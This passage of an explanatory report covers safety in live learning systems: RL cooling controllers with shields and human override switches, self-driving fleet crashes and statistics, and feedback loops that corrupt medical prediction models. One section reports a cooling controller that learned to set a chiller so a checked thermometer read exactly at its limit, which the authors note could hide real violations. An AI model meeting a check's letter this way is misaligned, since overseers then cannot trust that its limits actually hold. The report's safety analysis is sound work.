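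The learner can also ask a person when it is uncertain. Plaut points out that people take time to answer, so the system needs a safe way to wait, such as doing nothing or taking a fixed fallback action. It also has to recognise when it is uncertain, and this worked poorly in his group's CoinRun tests. One of the two best methods there asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, so it tended to ask when a level was taking a long time. Plaut notes that this succeeded only because heading for the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. If the wrong goal were dangerous, help could come too late.

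People's attention is also limited. In 2016 DeepMind and Google built a system that recommended settings for cooling data centres, and human operators checked and carried out each recommendation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators learned useful practices from the system but found it required too much effort and supervision. The operators asked whether it could make the changes itself.

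### Narrow jobs inside larger systems

Rawat finds that companies using RL in their operations usually give it one small part of a system they already trust. At DiDi, a ride-hailing company, RL estimates the future value of having a driver in a given place, while a conventional algorithm assigns drivers to passengers. On Tmall, Alibaba's shopping platform, a neural network chooses a target stock level for each product, and a simple formula subtracts what is already in the warehouse or on its way. By October 2025, this system managed more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

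Exploration is also less harmful when the system's job is narrow. In a 2015 trial at five hotels in Shanghai, a learning system chose only the average room discount, from three levels. In about 10% of cases it tried a random discount, never more than one level away from the best one known. An error could lose some bookings, but the discount could not exceed the highest of the three levels.

Rawat reports that gains measured against a live comparison are typically about 1 or 2%, while gains in simulations and tests on old data range from tens of percent to more than 100%. Savings from cooling are larger than most results from live use, so it matters how researchers measured those savings.

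### A cooling system that explored inside limits

Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, tested a learning controller at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. Its reward was low energy use. It chose each action as follows:

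1. Software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied 59 fixed constraints on actions, such as a chiller temperature between 40 and 52°F.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and 24 constrained measurements for each combination over the next 15 minutes.
3. The controller removed every combination for which the predicted measurement plus a safety margin exceeded its limit. The margin was the standard deviation of the ten predictions, so it grew when the networks disagreed.
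4. In 95% of cases the controller picked the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explored, choosing partly at random and favouring combinations that might turn out better than predicted.

The controller therefore took about 14 exploratory actions on a day when it ran the plant. All of them came from the combinations that had passed the filter, which served as a shield. The fixed constraints on actions were certain to hold, but the limits on measurements held only if the predictions were right. The team accepted a small number of violations.

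The building's conventional controller ran the equipment by default, and the learning system could take over only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional controller if the learning system broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or could not find any permitted action. Staff could also remove the learning system from control at any time, and an operator then had to turn the switch again before it could resume. The building's management software ran its own safety checks and could change an action before passing it to the equipment.

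The team rapidly retrained the controller in the field, with exploration, although Rawat describes it as trained offline because it learned from logged data. Every day the log grew with the results of the controller's own actions, and the team retrained the networks on data up to the latest day.

The team needed exploration because the networks could learn little from the old controller's records. That controller followed fixed rules and kept many settings the same, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and demand while ignoring the settings. Some choices of input data helped, but the networks still could not learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use. The team then trained them only on data from the learning controller, even though it had about ten times as much from the old one. The researchers suspected that the old records made it impossible to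 separate the effect of the pumps from the effect of the conditions in which the old rules used them. They did not have time to measure how much each change helped.

Writing the constraints was slow. Building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list them all in advance. Some constraints contradicted one another and left the controller with no permitted action. Others barred the learner from doing things the old controller did, so the team relaxed those rules.

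The controller also learned to work around a faulty sensor. One chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the main water thermometer, which the team used to check a limit of 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a success, and it was one if the main thermometer was right. However, the controller could not independently check which thermometer was wrong. If the main one had been reading too low, the controller would have kept the water too warm while the records showed no violation.

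### How much energy these systems save

The two experiments lasted about three months each. The learner and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers discarded the data from the first two hours after each switch. They compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learner used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, even though engineers had improved the old controller before the test. Both controllers sometimes broke the constraints on measurements, and the learner met them about as often as the old controller did.

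The savings grew during one of the experiments. Learning from more data may have caused this, but the team also fixed software during the test, and cooler autumn weather left more room for savings. The controller beat a good conventional one, but the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from continued learning.

Google's own data centres provide weaker evidence for larger savings. Gamble and Gao report that savings under their system's direct control rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months, which they attribute to the growing amount of data. But they compared the system with the centres' past performance instead of alternating it with the old controller. An earlier claim that neural network recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% also drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*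 (2026). Google's safeguards resembled those in the later building trials. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence, a local controller checked each instruction again, and operators could take back control.

Other companies avoided live exploration. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that online reinforcement learning could breach service requirements or cause unsafe temperatures. Meta trained its controller in a physics simulator and let it adjust only the amount of air that the fans supply, while the limits on temperature and humidity stayed fixed. In one region, a pilot that began in 2021 cut the supply fans' energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average.

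The strongest recent field result comes from *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which a controller learned from a commercial data centre's historical records without exploring there. Such records are narrow because they come from conventional controllers, which was also a problem in the building trials. To compensate, the researchers built some physics into their model, including which sensors and cooling units affect one another. In 2,000 hours of tests, the controller saved 14 to 21% of cooling energy, and the team reports no violations of safety or operating limits. Because violations were unacceptable in the data centre, the researchers compared their method with others on a small test system of 22 servers.

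A clean record over 2,000 hours is encouraging, but it does not rule out rare failures. If violations occurred at random at a steady rate of one every 670 hours, or roughly one a month, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 2,000 hours. The controller's reward also penalized high temperatures but let energy savings offset the penalty, so training alone did not guarantee that the controller would stay within the limits.

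Research from 2026 relies heavily on simulation. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) tests a faster-learning cooling controller in a virtual building. Each training run covers a full year of operation, so a thousand runs in a real building would take a thousand years. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (September 2026) concludes that evidence from real use has not kept up with the sophistication of the algorithms.

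## What have partly trained self-driving cars done on public roads?

Companies have developed self-driving cars largely on public roads, because rare situations happen there, but the people these cars might hit have not agreed to take part in a test. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres every second, so there is far less time to correct a mistake than in a cooling plant, where operators usually have several minutes. Two of the self-driving cars killed or badly injured pedestrians, but there is also good evidence that one company's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets.

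### How a fleet learns

In fleet learning, engineers periodically retrain one driving system that many cars share. Each car records what its sensors detect and what its software does. Engineers pick out useful events, such as sudden braking or a safety driver taking over, and staff label them, for example by marking which shapes are pedestrians. Engineers then retrain the model, often change some hand-written rules too, and test the new version centrally before the company sends it to the fleet. Each car's model stays frozen between updates, so the cars collect training data on public roads but don't learn while driving.

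*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Uber's test programme. In 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators in Tempe, Arizona. Operators used a tablet to tag unusual events and odd behaviour by the software, and staff regularly reviewed video from each car's eleven cameras. Operators who took control also marked whether the situation had been hazardous. Like the corrections in DAgger, these takeovers happened in situations that the software had got into.

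Uber's Volvo test cars all ran the same software version, as is normal in fleet learning. A single correction or mistake in shared software can therefore affect every car in a fleet of thousands.

### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

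| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of the woman | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and travelling along the next lane |
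| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; one-second delay before braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

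The car hit her at 39 mph. It had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead. Steady braking at less than 2 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the maximum the software could use, would have stopped the car within that distance.

This delay occurred because the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each change left the woman with no recorded movement, so the software treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record some movement, it predicted that she would follow the lane, as a car or a cyclist would. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

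Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her. If the strongest permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software only slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the severity of the impact.

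Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

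These choices left the operator as the main protection. Her phone was at the bottom of the centre console, and she looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named her distraction as the probable cause.

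It also found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. People tend to stop watching a machine that rarely fails, which the investigators call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. In autumn 2017, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. Managers seldom checked the videos of operators, even though 18 operators had been caught in reviews over the previous year breaking the rule against phones. The self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight and counted the woman's decision to cross there as a contributing factor.

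Training, design and supervision all failed in Tempe. The unstable classification suggests insufficient training, but the design made it fatal. A program that kept the woman's earlier positions could have detected that she was crossing the road, even without classifying her correctly. Uber later changed the software to keep earlier positions and allow for people crossing between junctions, and it removed the delay. In the company's own simulation, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

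Uber's cars had often encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks before the company changed the software to deal with them, so lack of experience does not explain the design fault. The cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that such encounters were routine. Recording events on the road improves a system only if engineers recognise which ones matter and act on them.

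The death is an example of harm from a system released before it was ready. Nothing the software learned on the road had made it worse. But the car was in Tempe partly to collect data for improving the system, so training it put pedestrians at risk.

### A pedestrian under a Cruise taxi

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her before it stopped. It then moved towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

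Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in 2024 that the software had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. The software was designed to pull out of traffic after such a collision, which makes sense when another car has dented a door but is dangerous when a person may be under the wheels. Better training might have prevented the mistake, but the design also allowed the car to move before anyone had ruled out that a person was underneath. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions.

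No operator was in the taxi, so supervision depended on the company and its regulators. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits. The DMV said this was partly because Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging, which Cruise at first disputed. According to a California State Assembly paper, Cruise lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a human operator. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

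### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Its cars normally have nobody in the driver's seat. When the company finds a safety defect, it files a recall with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and usually fixes the cars with a remote software update.

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo left the space for the cause blank, but the car had detected the water, so the fault is probably in the software that decides how to respond. The same day, Waymo temporarily restricted all 3,791 affected cars from places and weather with a high risk of flooding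 on faster roads while engineers worked on a permanent fix. In May, the company paused its service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes at least 13 incidents covered by Waymo's construction-zone recall. In April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had sent new software to all its driverless cars.

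The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three more Waymos entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November, and that the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo says that the California construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company has since stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, for which it is still developing a repair.

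Waymo's explanation of the incidents in May suggests problems with both training and design. According to its filing, the software failed to recognise construction zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo also appears to have supervised its fleet inadequately. It twice restricted freeway driving, made changes and allowed the cars back, and each time they entered closed lanes again.

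An earlier repair may also have failed. Waymo's cars had stopped for school buses and then driven on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions, in its description of the defect, features that keep Waymo's cars from obstructing priority vehicles, so a rule that was useful in one situation may have caused errors in another. Waymo finished updating the fleet in November 2025. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it.

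### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault. The number of injury crashes avoided comes from Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and the last two columns are calculated from the other two.

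| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | about 58 | about 3 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | about 1,026 | about 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | about 435 | about 78 |

Waymo calculates these figures itself. It bases the human rate on police reports and estimates of how far people drive in each area. It then raises the number of human injury crashes, because drivers do not report all the minor ones, while Waymo must report every contact. Clubic puts this correction at 32%. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three quarters.

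Waymo's researchers also published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. It covered about 56 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to Harvey (2025) in *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent.

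The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported, and they kept only 22% of 736 federal reports on automated vehicles, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The result does not depend on a few doubtful cases, because Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the correct share were about 70%, assuming it was the same for Waymo as for other companies. However, the advantage varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. The study also relied on mileage that Waymo provided voluntarily. Other companies do not have to publish theirs, so researchers cannot do the same analysis for them.

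In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), critics say that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, warns in the same article that company statistics can also serve as publicity and play down unusual failures and traffic jams. The first objection affects what we can conclude about the software from the figures, but not whether a pedestrian is safer near a Waymo than near an average car.

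Koopman's concern applies more strongly to the freeway incidents. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and it counts crashes, so it does not include a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Such driving could have put workers at serious risk without worsening Waymo's excellent published record.

Total crashes are also a misleading measure when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

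### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring their rate takes far more driving. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how much in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a company's cars drive n miles without a death, and the company wants to be 95% confident that the cars' true death rate is no higher than the human rate of p per mile.

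1. If the cars are exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − p.
2. If every mile carries the same independent risk, the chance of getting through n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. For 95% confidence, a perfect record has to be unlikely for cars this deadly, with a chance of at most 5%. So (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).
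5. When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3. The result is

n = 3/p

If human drivers have 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher (2.996 / 0.0000000109). A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

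One death in that time raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because the random error in a count is roughly its square root. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles do not provide this proof, although the total is close to 275 million. The 3/p rule applies only if no one died over the whole distance. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles also covers all American roads, including freeways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison is for city streets. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report on fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic.

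The same rule shows why researchers often study less serious crashes. Human drivers have 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles, so about 740,000 miles without such a crash would be enough to show a rate no worse than theirs. This would not show that the car's death rate is also no worse, because a car could be good at avoiding scrapes in slow traffic and still fail in a rare high-speed emergency.

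### Do miles driven by older software count?

The formula uses a single p for all n miles. A software update may change p, and nobody knows in advance by how much or in which direction.

Suppose one version drives 270 million miles without a death, and a new version then drives 5 million, also without a death. From the new version's miles alone, the company can conclude only that the new version's death rate is probably below 3 per 5 million miles, or 60 per 100 million, a limit 55 times the human rate. The combined 275 million miles are sufficient evidence only if the new version is at least as safe as the old one, which is what the company is trying to find out.

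Miles driven with older software are still useful evidence, because most updates change only part of it. If each version is safer than the last, older records understate the safety of the newest one. Waymo's falling crash rate in Los Angeles is consistent with such improvement. But the same weights in a neural network affect many decisions, so training that corrects one fault can change behaviour in situations that seem unrelated. Older miles are also weak evidence of safety in new conditions, since a fleet with an excellent record on city streets may have hardly any experience of freeway construction zones.

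Waiting for each version to build up its own record is not practical, because each one is out of date long before it could drive enough miles. Waymo says its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months. In the 12 months to November 2026, Waymo sent its fleet at least three safety updates, for school buses, construction zones and police officers directing traffic.

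The wait is much shorter for serious injuries. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash every 4.7 million miles. The company could therefore be 95% confident that a new version was no worse than human drivers on this measure after about 14 million miles without such a crash, which is less than a month of driving. But a month of summer driving would reveal little about how the version handles winter floods, so developers also need ways to test frequent updates that do not depend on road mileage alone.

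### RAND's case for not waiting

If nobody can prove in advance that a car is safe, governments have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, also of RAND, argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect cars would lead to more deaths. They modeled US road deaths over several decades to compare allowing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over the long term, waiting did not save lives overall in any of the conditions they tried, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

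A simplified example shows where such large numbers come from. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that is about 32,700 deaths a year. Suppose self-driving cars could drive a tenth of those miles, and laboratory work alone would make them 90% safer than human drivers in 15 years.

| Policy | Lives saved over the 15 years |
|---|---|
| Wait until the cars are 90% safer | 0 |
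| Release them now at 10% safer, with no improvement until year 15 | about 4,900 |
| Release them now at 10% safer, with road experience making them 90% safer after 10 years | about 18,000 |

In the last case, almost three quarters of the benefit comes from faster learning rather than from the cars' modest advantage at the start. RAND's argument is therefore strongest if experience on the road speeds up improvement. That does not happen automatically. Uber failed to allow for pedestrians it had met many times, and Waymo repeatedly had trouble with closed lanes.

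The argument also assumes that someone can tell when the cars have become 10% safer. If their observed death rate were exactly 10% below the human rate, ruling out chance with 95% confidence would take about 22 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 243 deaths and the new cars about 219. Waymo would need more than a century to drive that far at its present pace. A regulator could easily approve cars that were actually 10% more dangerous than human drivers, which in the example above would cause about 330 extra deaths a year.

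Kalra and Groves could reply that a wide release would reveal the mistake quickly, since a fleet driving a tenth of all American miles would cover 22 billion in about four weeks. But this requires companies to report crashes and mileage consistently, and authorities to act on the results. IIHS president David Harkey has said that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae.

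An early release can also slow development if it goes badly. Uber stopped all its road tests for nine months after the death in Tempe, and when it resumed, it limited them to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Cruise's taxi business did not recover from its crash. If early deaths lead the public to reject the technology, the lives that later versions would have saved are also lost. Even cars that were 10% safer overall could still be more dangerous for cyclists or road workers, who get no ride in return and have not been asked for their consent.

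Regulators can allow self-driving cars in conditions where the evidence is good and keep them out of others, as California did when it banned Waymo from freeways but not from city streets. On city streets, Waymo's record is already much better than RAND's threshold of 10%, at least for injuries, so waiting for near-perfection there would probably do more harm than good. On freeways, the company has yet to show that its cars can reliably recognise a closed lane and stay out of it.

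## What goes wrong when a medical model learns from the patients it treats?

If a model warns doctors that a patient is about to become seriously ill and they treat her in time, her record shows a patient who stayed well. A model that later trains on this record learns that patients like her are safe. By contrast, when a self-driving car brakes in time for a pedestrian, its recording still shows the pedestrian, so engineers can see the danger.

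### Locked and adaptive models

People who work on medical software usually call a frozen model "locked" and one that keeps changing after release "adaptive". The US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), written for manufacturers, covers two ways of updating a model. In manual updating, people review or carry out at least some of the steps. In automatic updating, or "continuous learning", software makes the changes by itself.

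Hospitals want to update their models because their patients, equipment and treatments change. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of automatic sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* measured the benefit of retraining a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. The researchers trained the model on records from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. Without retraining, the model still ranked patients well, but its forecast of the number of beds needed each day was off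 by about seven on average, compared with almost zero on the training data.

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* found a similar effect in children. The average gap between predicted and actual risk was 3.1 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5.2 with none. Both studies were simulations, so no doctor acted on the predictions and the models could not affect the records they learned from.

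### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies medical record software to many US hospitals, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the patients for whom an alert is most useful.

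The model's original training explains much of the gap. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated the start of sepsis to the moment a doctor intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher alert threshold would reduce false alarms. However, it would also miss more patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an AUC of 0.65, so the poor performance was not limited to Michigan.

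Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the site, and the old one's was 0.65 to 0.84. False alarms remain common, and with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting.

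By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one.

The weak first version is an example of a system released before it was trained well enough. Its successor may have affected the data used to evaluate it. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors order both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, and the patient's organs are failing. An alert can prompt a doctor to place those orders, so the patient may then be recorded as a case and the alert counted as correct. Wong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy. They found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. However, the unchanged rates also provide no evidence that the new alerts prevented sepsis, and the study was not designed to measure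 deaths.

### How a prevented case misleads the next model

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis if no one warns their doctors. A model flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Doctors treat everyone it flags, and treatment prevents half of those 80 cases.

| | 200 flagged patients | 800 other patients | Total cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis without alerts | 80 (40%) | 20 (2.5%) | 100 |
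| Sepsis in the hospital's records | 40 (20%) | 20 (2.5%) | 60 |

Every record is accurate, but the flagged patients now look half as risky as they would be without the alerts. A model retrained on these records learns that their risk is 20%. If the hospital sends an alert only when the risk is above 25%, the new model will not flag them. The 40 patients whom the old model's alerts had protected then develop sepsis, and the total number of cases returns to 100.

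In general,

recorded risk = r × (1 − a × e)

where r is the risk without an alert, a is the share of alerts that doctors act on and e is the share of cases that treatment prevents. Here the recorded risk is 0.4 × (1 − 1 × 0.5) = 0.2. If doctors acted on only 60% of alerts, it would be 0.28, and the new model would still flag these patients. The records are therefore most misleading when doctors trust the model and treatment works well.

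If the hospital retrained the model on records from the period without alerts, the model would learn the 40% risk again and the alerts would return. A hospital that always trained on only its latest records could swing between protecting these patients and ignoring them. Mixing in older records would make the swings smaller.

The same effect makes a good model look bad. In the example, the model flagged 80% of the cases that would have occurred, but in the records it appears to have caught only 40 of 60, or 67%. The share of its alerts that look correct falls from 40% to 20%. A manager who sees these figures may decide that the model is out of date and have it retrained, and the retraining causes the harm.

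### What the simulations found

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with the records of about 130,000 intensive care patients. In one experiment, they divided the records into ten periods and trained a model to predict deaths. They then changed some of the deaths it had correctly predicted in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warning, and retrained the model. After each retraining, they reset the threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

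Even when warnings prevented only 5% of the predicted deaths, one retraining lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. The model's specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%, which raised the number of false alarms per 1,000 survivors from 560 to 730. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the sepsis example. In the version published in 2023, the model lost 9 to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, according to I.M. Matters.

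This effect is large for so few prevented deaths, which may not be its only cause. The simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as safe, to represent neglect by doctors who trusted a low score. Such deaths are very hard to predict, so a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must flag many more people.

One model can also spoil the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model that predicts acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal, and then trained a new model to predict deaths. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings prevented an injury, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the data. The published study reports that the new model lost 8 to 15% of its specificity. When two models ran at the same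 time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28%, because acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and made the other prediction out of date.

A feedback loop can also make a model predict bad outcomes too often. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a patient whose death a model wrongly predicts. Doctors who trust the prediction give her only palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the disease. She dies as a result, and her record appears to confirm the prediction.

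The researchers simulated this with 31,269 stays in intensive care, relabeling survivors as deaths when the model had wrongly predicted that they would die. The false alarm rate started at 20% and, if doctors always believed the model, kept rising as the updates continued. Without this feedback loop, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with the loop it did worse.

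The false alarm rate rose fastest with live updating, which took one training step on only the newest data. Retraining on only the past year's data, which earlier researchers had recommended for adapting quickly, was also among the worst methods. The rate rose more slowly when the original training data was included, and when doctors overruled the model more often. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have missed the problem in one test, where the AUC stayed almost constant while false alarms multiplied. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, and only the cutoff for flagging them had moved.

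Adam and colleagues call their work a worst-case analysis, and real doctors overrule models. But the two studies together suggest that a hospital cannot correct for feedback by adding a fixed amount to every risk score. Early treatment for sepsis removes some cases from the records, while antibiotic orders prompted by alerts may add others, and the net effect could differ between wards.

Developers already face this problem outside simulations. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes a new version of a Scottish risk score. Family doctors can see the previous version's scores and may act on them, so the new version's training data may include the results of their actions.

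### Possible remedies and their costs

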